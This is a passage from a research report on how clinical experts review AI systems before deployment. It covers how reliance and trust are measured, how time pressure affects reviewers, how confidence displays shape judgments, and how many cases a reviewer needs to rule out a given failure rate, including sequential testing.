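Whether physicians trust too much or too little can depend on the kind of AI. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) had physicians rank the outputs they would rely on and counted a first-place ranking as trust. The rate of trusting wrong outputs was 24% for an agentic system, which works through a case in several steps, and 27% for a plain reasoning model. But the rate of distrusting correct outputs was 5% for the agentic system and 53% for the reasoning model. Ranking is a crude measure of trust, because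 a physician who thinks all the outputs are poor still has to put one first.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures of trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to show when a clinical tool is useful. For example, a physician might ignore a correct sepsis alert because the patient is already on antibiotics. A reliance study would count this as under-reliance, even though the alert added no useful information.

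### From missed errors to a wrong failure rate

An expert who misses errors on single cases will also misjudge the system, unless somebody else supplies the right answers. Let e be the true failure rate, d the share of the errors that the expert notices, and f the share of correct outputs that the expert wrongly marks as errors. The failure rate the expert records will be, on average,

e × d + (1 − e) × f.

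Suppose a program fails on 10% of cases and the expert wrongly faults 2% of its correct outputs.

| Share of errors the expert notices | Failure rate the expert records |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10.8% |
| 65% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 4.8% |

The 65% is close to the rate at which physicians in Chanda's study kept a correct answer despite wrong advice. The 30% is about what radiologists in Spitzer's study achieved with the ranked list. Experts asked to look for faults should notice more than those seeking help with a diagnosis, so a careful review may do better than either figure.

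Reading more outputs does not correct for the errors an expert misses. If an AI system errs on 16% of its outputs and an expert notices 30% of those errors, reading 1,000 outputs will produce a precise but wrong estimate of about 4.8%. Establishing the right answers, for instance from biopsy results or a panel of specialists, can be a better use of review time than reading more outputs.

### Predicting how a model will do on new cases

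Even an expert who grades perfectly has to predict how the system will do on cases nobody has tried. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how lay people make such predictions. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles.

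For most random pairs of questions, people changed nothing. When they did revise, their revisions followed patterns. A wrong answer about chemistry is likely to change expectations about a question on metabolism, and a wrong answer to an easy question counts against the model on hard ones too, while a right answer to an easy question proves little. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these revisions and used its predictions in place of people's. They then compared the expectations with the real answers of eight language models, scoring each expectation as

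y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b).

Here y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not, b is the probability the person gave that the answer was right, and α is how many times worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to reject a right one. α corresponds to the ratio of G to N in a deployment decision, so an α of 9 gives a threshold of 90%. The researchers rescaled the scores so that perfect foresight scores 1.

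| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 90% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B), the weakest at 50% | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% threshold and last at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. However, the differences at 99% are tiny, and the rescaling doesn't account for GPT-4 making fewer mistakes. The low scores are more informative than the ranking. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, so a score of 0.38 means that people would have given the model, on average, a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right. This figure was about the same for the weakest and strongest models.

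Seeing more answers may not correct these expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves. They also expected an agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. When people don't know how an AI will behave, they seem to rely on what they know about other people. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted an AI's choices in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were much closer to human participants' choices than to the AI's.

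None of this work had domain experts predict how a system would do in their own field. Experts should be better than non-experts at grading the answers they see, but it is unknown whether they are also better at using those answers to predict how the system will do on the next hundred cases.

### Why success on a hard case misleads

When a person can solve a hard problem, that is good evidence they can solve easier ones, because both usually depend on the same training. A radiologist who spots a hairline fracture of the wrist will almost certainly spot a snapped forearm. An AI may have learned the two tasks separately, from different examples, so it can be good at spotting hairline fractures and unreliable at spotting obvious breaks.

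Suppose half of all trainee radiologists are strong and half are weak. Strong trainees get 90% of hard cases and 99% of easy ones right, and weak trainees get 10% and 80%. Before seeing any work, a supervisor should expect a trainee to get an easy case right 89.5% of the time. After one success on a hard case, the chance that the trainee is strong rises from 50% to 90%, and the expected accuracy on easy cases rises to

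0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 97.1%.

Now suppose an AI program also gets 89.5% of easy cases right, but its success on hard cases is unrelated to its success on easy ones. A supervisor who reasons as before from a hard case will expect errors on 2.9% of easy cases, but the program will make them on 10.5%, more than three times as many. Real programs presumably fall between these extremes.

Vafa and colleagues give two examples from Llama-2 (70B). The model worked out a quantity in an economics problem but failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked players swapping positions in a football puzzle but failed on an almost identical puzzle. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right. Current models are much more capable than Llama-2 and no longer make these particular errors, but it is unclear whether their remaining errors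 occur where an expert reviewer would expect them.

Errors on easy cases mislead in the opposite direction. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that detects people in driverless rail traffic. Missing a person who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing someone a human would easily have seen lowered it by about 12 points more than that. The extra penalty would make sense for a human lookout, who might have fallen asleep, but one such miss by an AI is a reason to test more easy cases and find out how often it happens.

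A short review of only an expert's trickiest cases is a poor basis for judging a medical AI system, even if the system gets them all right, because most of its patients will have ordinary cases.

### What confidence scores and stated limitations do

Developers could try to help reviewers by having the AI show its confidence level. Most experiments on this used lay people, and the results are mixed.

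Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a simulated AI that was right half the time and labelled its confidence as high, medium or low. On eight puzzles the labels were correct (high when the AI was right and low when it was wrong), and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. On seven puzzles the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The correct labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, which no real program could do.

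People also find it hard to notice when an AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people guess where photographs of cities were taken, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem. The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 points when its average confidence matched its accuracy, 7.2 when its confidence was too high and 6.5 when it was too low.

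In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low, and showed them during practice whether each answer was right. About three quarters now recognised that the confidence was wrong. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as good as before, and rejected more of its correct advice. Their results did not improve overall. An expert who learns that an AI overstates its confidence could similarly reject one accurate enough to use.

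A well-calibrated figure may not lead to a well-calibrated decision either. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed non-experts forecasts of rain or of loan repayment and asked what they would do. Calibrating the model was not enough to bring their decisions into line with its forecasts. The researchers suspected that people bend probabilities in the way prospect theory describes, this being a theory of how people weigh risks. In it, a stated probability p feels like

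w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Nizri and colleagues used a γ of 0.71 for Americans, which means that a stated 90% feels like 79%, 99% feels like 95%, and 10% feels like 17%. When they adjusted the displayed figures to undo this distortion, people's decisions followed the forecasts more closely. Reported trust did not differ between methods, which is another reason not to use trust ratings as a measure of good judgment. A drawback of the adjustment is that it requires deliberately showing people false figures.

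Describing a system's weaknesses to people improves their calibration a little. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's verdicts on 15 images of skin lesions. One group had first learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the verdict a lot. This brought their ratings of individual verdicts closer to the AI's real performance, but not their trust in the system as a whole. People's calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, though nobody told them which verdicts were right. The set of cases a person saw explained much more of the variation than what they had learned beforehand.

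The dermatologists in Chanda's study gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, even though they could check the output against their own knowledge. Being able to check may make experts less influenced by confidence scores, but this result gives reason to doubt it.

### Can experts trust their intuition about a system?

An experienced clinician may feel after an hour that a program is sound. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that such a feeling deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and people must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. Kahneman and Klein warned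 that confidence is not evidence of skill, because people without the skill can feel just as sure. They also noted that professionals may have expertise in some of their tasks and none in others.

A one-off review of an AI system partly meets the first condition. A program that doesn't change will have a stable failure rate, and its errors may cluster in types of cases that someone could learn to recognize, such as fractures in children. But the cues that experts know from their own work, such as how difficult a case looks, may not predict where the program fails. A new version can also change which cases it gets wrong.

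The second condition is harder to meet because reviewers often have no confirmed diagnoses to check against. The quick learning in Li and Steyvers's dot-colour experiment suggests that this problem can be fixed for single outputs.

Feedback on deployment decisions is much scarcer. Suppose an expert reviews four systems a year and approves three. After five years, the expert has 15 approvals to learn from, but their outcomes emerged slowly and are hard to separate from the effects of changes in staff and patients. If the expert is 95% confident in each approval but right only 80% of the time, there is about a one in six chance that at most one of the 15 turns out badly. The record would seem to confirm the expert's confidence. The expert learns nothing from the five rejected systems because nobody used them, so a habit of wrongly rejecting systems could go unnoticed for a whole career.

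## What does time pressure do to experts who check AI outputs?

People who have to hurry usually give an AI's advice more weight than people who don't. In the main experiment with experts, this effect was small, and how much harm it did is uncertain. Lay people have shown larger effects. Almost all the evidence concerns single outputs, with time limits from 4 seconds to about a minute per case. The participants were also using the AI's advice to reach an answer, whereas a pre-deployment reviewer judges the AI itself.

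### Tumour estimates in ten seconds

Before a laboratory tests a tumour sample for mutations, a pathologist estimates by eye what share of its cells are tumour cells, because a test can miss mutations if the share is too low. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts made such estimates for 20 images. Twenty-five of them were pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. They first worked alone, and two weeks later they saw the same images with an AI's estimates. The AI was a real program that did very well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

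Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, calculated that reading an image and typing an answer takes at least about seven seconds. Pilot testers found that too short, so the team set the time limit at ten seconds, the fastest tester's average time. The image blurred after three quarters of the time, but participants could still answer after the limit.

| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
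|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Experts with the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Cases where wrong advice overturned a right estimate | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The experts made significantly fewer errors with the AI, but they all used it in the second round, so practice may explain part of the gain. The countdown significantly harmed performance only when the experts worked alone, and that effect was barely significant (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test).

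The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone ended up on the wrong side along with the AI. Correct advice fixed a wrong estimate only 29 times, even though the AI improved the average estimate. Some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because two estimates made two weeks apart will differ anyway. Nobody repeated the task alone, so it is unclear how often that happens.

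Nineteen of the 38 reversals happened with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few reversals, the true reversal rate with the countdown could still be about four percentage points higher or lower than the rate without it.

The evidence that time pressure made the reversals more severe is also weak. The average error in these cases was 8.4 points larger with the countdown, but the errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points. The researchers ran no significance test. A rough calculation from their figures gives a 95% interval for the difference of 4 points smaller to 21 points larger.

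There is better evidence that the experts moved closer to the AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, fitted this equation to the same data:

final estimate = constant + a × expert's own estimate + b × AI's estimate.

With the countdown, the weight on the expert's own estimate (a) fell from 0.57 to 0.50, and the weight on the AI's (b) rose from 0.41 to 0.48. If an expert working alone would say 20% and the AI says 40%, the equation without its constant gives a final estimate of 27.8% without the countdown and 29.2% with it. That 1.4-point shift is much too small to explain an 8-point increase in error. If the reversals really were worse under pressure, the advice must have moved the experts much more than usual in those cases.

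The researchers also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's figure, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown (p = 0.017). Experience made a bigger difference, with the most experienced of four groups scoring about 0.18 lower than the least experienced, other things being equal. However, only two participants had less than five years' experience.

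The experts' average confidence was 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it, so hurried reviewers may not feel less sure of their answers.

Rosbach and colleagues had also expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, in which experts accept wrong advice because it matches their own mistake. For final estimates that were wrong, they compared the expert's distance from the AI's figure before and after the advice. Each extra point of distance before the advice was associated with an extra 0.65 points after it without the countdown, and 0.56 with it. They took this as a sign that time pressure weakened the bias. However, the same result would appear if time pressure made experts give more weight to all advice. Experts who always moved 35% of the way towards the AI's figure without the countdown and 44% with it would produce the same two numbers.

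### Logic puzzles and spam reviews

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect among online workers, who chose medicines for imaginary aliens by following a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without a timer or with a timer and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. Some saw the AI's advice along with the puzzle, while others saw it only after answering and could then revise their answer.

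In the table, a second-best medicine earns half a point towards accuracy. Over-reliance is how often people gave the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best.

| | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

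People who saw the AI's advice from the start cut their time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41 and lost only three points of accuracy, but they repeated many more of the AI's mistakes. People who had to answer first cut their time from 79 seconds to 55, and their over-reliance rose less. People without AI lost 15 points of accuracy.

People who over-relied on the AI in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten, with or without the timer. The half who relied less on the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people without it. Under time pressure, the other half did no better than the AI. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, people who tended to over-rely scored 70% when they had to answer before seeing the AI's advice and 55% when they saw it immediately. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify these people in advance, so an organisation choosing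 reviewers would learn more by testing candidates on some outputs with known errors.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. Over-reliance on advice shown with the puzzle was not significantly higher with the timer. One reason may be that people who had worked against the timer kept up their pace after it was gone, which made the two kinds of block more alike.

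Time pressure can also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People judge such reviews correctly only about 55% of the time, and the AI was right on exactly half of the reviews in the experiment. Participants judged each review, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. In one condition, they earned a bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds. A third saw no explanation of the AI's verdict, a third saw the words that had influenced it, and a third read an explanation written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT could have written an equally fluent explanation for the opposite verdict.

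The time limit reduced accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. Participants averaged 20 seconds per timed review, which was faster than necessary, since the 30 seconds they took in the other conditions would have just fit within the limit. Under time pressure, with either kind of explanation, they accepted less of the AI's correct advice and more often gave up their own correct answers when the AI was wrong. One participant reported simply going along with the AI on the timed reviews, but if everyone had done that, they would also have accepted more of the correct advice. ChatGPT's explanations helped people use the advice better only when there was no time limit. These differences in reliance are tentative, because in the statistical models time pressure predicted accuracy but neither measure of reliance.

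In another condition, participants lost money for each wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first judgment, but their accuracy barely changed, which suggests that extra time helps little when people don't know what to look for.

Two newer studies offer little evidence about checking outputs because of how they were designed. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 Belgian military cadets and officers had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone attack. Participants felt slightly less responsible under the shorter limit, but the paper reports no effect of time or AI advice on how often they attacked. It doesn't give the rate at which they followed wrong advice. In *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself* (Shajari, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 30 computing students advised an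 AI that was playing Pac-Man, with a five-second limit in one of two rounds. Of the 15 who faced the limit in the first round, 8 said their self-confidence had fallen, compared with none of the 15 who began without it. Trust in the AI rose by a similar amount in both groups. This is a modest reason to let reviewers get used to a system before hurrying them, but the students were not checking the AI's work.

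### Evidence, thresholds and starting points

Psychologists often describe quick decisions as a gradual accumulation of evidence. A person takes in clues, some of them misleading, until the balance in favour of one answer reaches a threshold. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of such models for behaviour in traffic, calls the average speed and direction of this process drift. The process can start closer to one answer because of what the person already expects. According to *Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry* (2013), the threshold determines how much evidence the person needs before responding.

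A deadline can lower the threshold, the amount of evidence an expert needs before deciding, and AI advice can shift the expert's starting point towards the AI's answer. When the threshold is low, the starting point matters more because the expert gathers less evidence that could outweigh it. *Hitting probabilities for fast stochastic search* (2024) proves that as the deadline gets tighter, the chance that a person chooses the answer they leaned towards at the start approaches 100%, even if the evidence points the other way.

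For example, a radiologist is deciding whether a mark on an X-ray is a fracture. Each clue points to the right answer with a probability of 60%. Without a deadline, the radiologist decides once the clues for one answer outnumber the clues for the other by six, which takes about 25 clues on average. In a hurry, a lead of three is enough, which takes about eight. The AI's advice counts as two clues. The probability of a right answer is then

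(1 − r^(k + s)) / (1 − r^(2k)).

Here r is the ratio of misleading to helpful clues (0.4/0.6), k is the lead the radiologist needs, and s is 2 if the advice is right, −2 if it is wrong, and 0 if there is no advice.

| | Radiologist's accuracy, lead of six | Radiologist's accuracy, lead of three |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 92% | 77% |
| Right advice | 97% | 95% |
| Wrong advice | 81% | 37% |
| AI that is right 90% of the time | 95% | 89% |
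| AI that is right 50% of the time | 89% | 66% |

Wrong advice lowers the radiologist's accuracy by 11 percentage points without a deadline and by 41 with one. But time pressure also makes good advice more valuable. An AI that is right 90% of the time raises accuracy by about 3 points without a deadline and 12 with one, while an AI that is right half the time lowers it by about 3 and 11 points, respectively. With or without a deadline, the advice improves accuracy if the AI is right more than about 69% of the time, because the radiologist treats the advice as two clues, which is the right weight for an AI with that accuracy.

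The numbers are invented, and none of the experiments with AI advice tested this account directly. Research on more complex decisions gives it some support. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found that chess players decide faster under time pressure and more slowly when the position is difficult, as these models predict. The model also fits the spam reviews. If each clue is no better than a coin toss, waiting for a larger lead takes longer but doesn't improve accuracy.

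### Why the results conflict

Experiments find different effects partly because of when people see the AI's advice. Advice that comes first can shift the starting point of the whole judgment. If it comes after a person has decided, they need time to reconsider, and a deadline can prevent that. A study by Cao and colleagues, summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, separated the time to look at a case before a first answer from the time to reconsider afterwards. Shortening the first did not consistently change reliance on the AI, while shortening the second usually reduced it. An experiment can therefore find more or less reliance depending on which stage it shortens.

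Time limits also differ in how tight they are for the task. Ten seconds is short for an expert estimating tumour cells, but pathologists normally make these estimates quickly. The alien puzzles had a 60-second limit, but people without AI took 86 seconds when nobody hurried them. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the AI's errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25. They also describe one by Rieger and Manzey in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each luggage X-ray, and the shorter limit affected performance with or without automated advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite the luggage experiment as an example of people relying less on automation when time was short.

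The results also depend on how researchers count mistakes. A pathologist's estimate can move a point or two closer to the AI's without crossing the 25% cutoff, so reliance can rise while the number of reversals stays the same. In the alien puzzles, people had to choose one medicine, so accepting the AI's suggestion meant adopting its whole answer.

Extra reliance on an AI does more harm when the AI is less accurate. In the alien puzzles, most of the advice was good, which helps explain why people repeated many more errors yet lost little accuracy. The AI's first two recommendations were also always right, because the researchers didn't want early mistakes to put people off. That may have made people more willing to follow it later. With spam reviews, the AI's advice was no better than chance, so relying on it could not make up for lost time.

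### When leaning on the AI makes sense

A person who is short of time should rely more on an AI if the deadline harms their own judgment more than the AI's, as it did in the alien puzzles. The AI was 70% accurate, while unaided people were 66% accurate without a timer and 51% accurate with one. The AI's advantage was therefore 4 percentage points without the timer and 19 with it.

*The PERFORM Study* found a similar pattern among doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology, who answered questions without AI. Their accuracy was 73.2% without a time limit and 49.6% with one, while language models scored 76.9% and 67.5% on the same test. Adjusting for question difficulty raised the trainees' timed score to 56.5%, still 11 points behind the models. A trainee with only seconds to answer and no reason to doubt the model would often do well to accept its answer.

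Deferring to a good AI may help a clinician treat more patients correctly, but it is harmful in a review before deployment because a reviewer who defers is no longer measuring how good the AI is. Suppose reviewers of the earlier program, which fails on 10% of cases, wrongly fault 2% of its correct outputs and miss its errors as often as people repeated the AI's mistakes in the alien puzzles.

| | Failure rate recorded, no timer | Failure rate recorded, timer |
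|---|---|---|
| Reviewers see the output with the case | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Reviewers answer first, then see the output | 8.2% | 7.4% |

The real gap may be smaller, since reviewers would be looking for errors. But haste still makes the program look safer than it is, and more so when reviewers see its output before forming their own view.

### From seconds to days

These experiments are weak evidence about a review that lasts several days. A pathologist with ten seconds can only look less carefully, while a team with three days can review fewer cases and still give each one enough time. The team's estimate of the failure rate then becomes less precise, but its judgment of each case need not get worse. Reviewers can also consult colleagues, look up a confirmed diagnosis or return to a case the next morning. But they may get tired or bored over several days, which a 20-minute experiment would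 not detect.

Few experiments have compared longer time limits. *Offloading Score* (2026) gave 20 people one hour and another 20 people four hours to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. The researchers took it as established that time pressure increases reliance on AI and checked whether their new measure of reliance would detect the increase, so the experiment isn't an independent test of the effect.

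The findings apply most directly when a deadline reduces the time per case. If a hospital asks two radiologists to check 120 X-rays each in an afternoon instead of 60, the time per X-ray falls from four minutes to two. Whether that does harm depends on how long they need, and none of these studies tested limits that long with radiologists. Recording their own reading before they see the program's somewhat protects radiologists from being drawn towards its answer. In the timed version of the alien experiment, answering first took about 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

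The accumulation model may also describe how an expert judges a whole system. Each case would be a piece of evidence, the supplier's reputation would set the starting point, and a deadline would lower the number of cases the expert wants to see before deciding. An expert who expects a good product would then be more likely to approve it after a short review than after a long one, even if the error rate were the same in both. This is plausible, but it extrapolates from choices people make in seconds. Studies of institutional deadlines for drugs and patents are closer to deployment decisions.

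## How many cases must experts see before a verdict is justified?

If experts see no failures, they need to review 59 cases to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, 299 to rule out 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. They need more cases if they miss some failures or if the cases resemble one another, and may need fewer if there is already good reason to think the system is sound. These figures apply to whole systems and come mostly from probability theory, not from observing experts at work. They show the most that a set of cases can prove, which may differ from what reviewers conclude.

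### Counting clean cases

Suppose a program fails on a share p of the cases in its intended use, and a reviewer checks n of those cases, drawn at random. Each case is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the reviewer needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

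n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59 cases. The table shows how often a program would get through reviews of different lengths without a failure.

| True failure rate | 30 cases | 59 cases | 299 cases | 2,995 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 74% | 55% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 94% | 74% | 5% |

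If a hospital approved every program that handled 30 cases without a failure, it would approve about one in five of the programs that fail on one patient in 20.

Surgeons have long used a shortcut for the same calculation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended estimating the upper limit of the complication rate by dividing three by the number of patients treated without a complication. After 30 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

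*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to eight widely used sets of prompts for testing AI models, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 prompts.

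The people making the decision choose the value of p in the formula. For language models in healthcare, acceptable thresholds for many measures are still being worked out, according to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026).

Requiring zero failures guards against approving a bad program, but it often leads reviewers to reject a good one. A program with a true failure rate of 1%, which a hospital might be happy with, has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 cases. Reviewers can allow some failures if they look at more cases. They can still rule out a 5% failure rate after one failure in 93 cases, two in 124 or four in 181. A program that fails 1% of the time would pass the 181-case test about 96% of the time.

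### When the reviewer misses failures

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer catches only a share s of them, the chance of noticing a failure in any one case is p × s, which takes the place of p:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps).

Veterinary scientists make this adjustment when they test whether a country is free of a disease, because blood tests miss some infected animals. Stevenson (2021) describes several versions in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*. In *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, the aim was to detect the disease if at least 3.5% of herds had it, using a test that catches 80% of infections. Multiplying the two percentages gives 2.8%, and the formula then gives 106 herds, the same number as in the report.

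The next table applies the formula to a 1% failure rate, with three minutes for each case.

| Share of failures the reviewer catches | Clean cases needed | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 15 |
| 90% | 332 | 17 |
| 70% | 427 | 21 |
| 30% | 998 | 50 |

Any of the last three rows could describe a real expert. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites evidence that experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but consequential errors in reports. The 70% and 30% rows are close to the rates at which physicians in Chanda's study and radiologists given the ranked list in Spitzer's study resisted wrong advice.

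Adding a second reviewer makes sense when cases are scarcer than reviewers' time, because it reduces the number of cases needed but increases the total hours. If two reviewers each catch 70% of failures, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91%. They then need 328 cases instead of 427, but both have to read every case, which takes 33 person-hours instead of 21.

Reviewing more cases does not help with a kind of failure that the reviewer never notices. Missing information is a likely example. According to *For the record*, a review of tools that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, omissions may be especially hard to spot because the clinician has to realise that something is absent. If a program leaves out allergies and the reviewer has no recording to compare the note with, s is close to zero for that failure, and 10,000 notes in which the reviewer found no problems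 would be little evidence that the program records allergies reliably.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly faults 2% of correct outputs would flag about six of 299 cases even if the program were perfect, and would have only a 0.2% chance of flagging none. Someone therefore has to check whether each flagged output is actually wrong, perhaps by consulting a colleague or a later test result, before counting it as a failure. The hours in the table don't include that work.

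### From cases to hours

At three minutes a case, one expert could review 427 cases in about three working days, and five experts splitting the cases would need a little over four hours each. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% would take three hours with a reviewer who catches every failure and a little over four with one who catches 70% of them. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take 150 and 214 hours, respectively.

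The time per case matters as much as the number of cases. In *For the record*, clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, 427 cases would take 32 hours. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes a cancer-care test with 2,005 items. At about two minutes each, checking them all would have taken each oncologist around 67 hours. Instead, two oncologists checked a sample of 225, with both reviewing 25 of them, to see whether the automatic scoring agreed with clinicians. At the same pace, that comes to roughly eight person-hours.

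In the two invented reviews from the start of this report, the hospital's radiologists looked at 120 X-rays in eight person-hours, and the developer's biosecurity specialists had 180 conversations in 120 person-hours. If the radiologists saw no failures and missed none, they could rule out a failure rate above about 2.5%. The same result would let the specialists rule out a rate above about 1.7% if their conversations were a random sample of real use. Lowering that limit to 1% would take them about 200 person-hours at 40 minutes per conversation.

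### Stopping early

A reviewer who finds three serious failures in the first ten cases shouldn't have to read another 289. But reviewers who recalculate an ordinary significance test after every case and stop at the first significant result are certain to condemn a sound system eventually (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*).

The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with a test that lets reviewers check the results after every case. The reviewer picks two failure rates, one acceptable and one unacceptable. After each case, the reviewer divides the probability of the results so far at the unacceptable rate by their probability at the acceptable rate. A high ratio is evidence that the system fails too often.

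In this example, a 1% failure rate is acceptable, a 5% rate is unacceptable, and the risk of each kind of mistake is set at 5%. The ratio is the probability of the results so far at the 5% failure rate divided by their probability at the 1% rate. Each clean case multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5. The reviewer rejects the system when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, accepts it when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, and continues the review while it is between those limits.

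If every case is clean, the number needed to accept is

ln(19) / ln(0.99/0.95) = 2.944 / 0.0412 = 71.4,

or 72 cases, which take 3.6 hours at three minutes each. Two failures multiply the ratio by 25, and six clean cases bring it down to 25 × 0.96^6, which is about 19.5 and still above 19. A seventh clean case would bring it to about 18.7. Two failures within the first eight cases are therefore enough to reject.

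| Failures so far | Reject if the latest failure came within the first | Accept if there are no more failures by case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 112 |
| 2 | 8 cases | 152 |
| 3 | 48 cases | 192 |

Each failure offsets about 39 clean cases. On average, the test needs about 112 cases if the true failure rate is 1% and about 79 if it is 5%, compared with 181 for a plan with the same risks and a number of cases fixed in advance. These are averages, and a review with a few scattered failures can run past 181 cases. If the reviewer catches only 70% of failures, the observed rates fall to 0.7% and 3.5%, and a clean run needs 103 cases instead of 72.

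Zhou and colleagues extend Wald's idea to audits in which the reviewer also chooses which cases to examine next. They note that people who build AI systems often assemble only 10 to 50 test cases and decide as they go which ones to add. In their method, the reviewer names a group of cases that the system may be handling badly, draws one at random and updates a similar ratio. Once the ratio reaches 20, the reviewer can conclude that some sizeable group falls below the required standard. The risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however the reviewer chose the groups.

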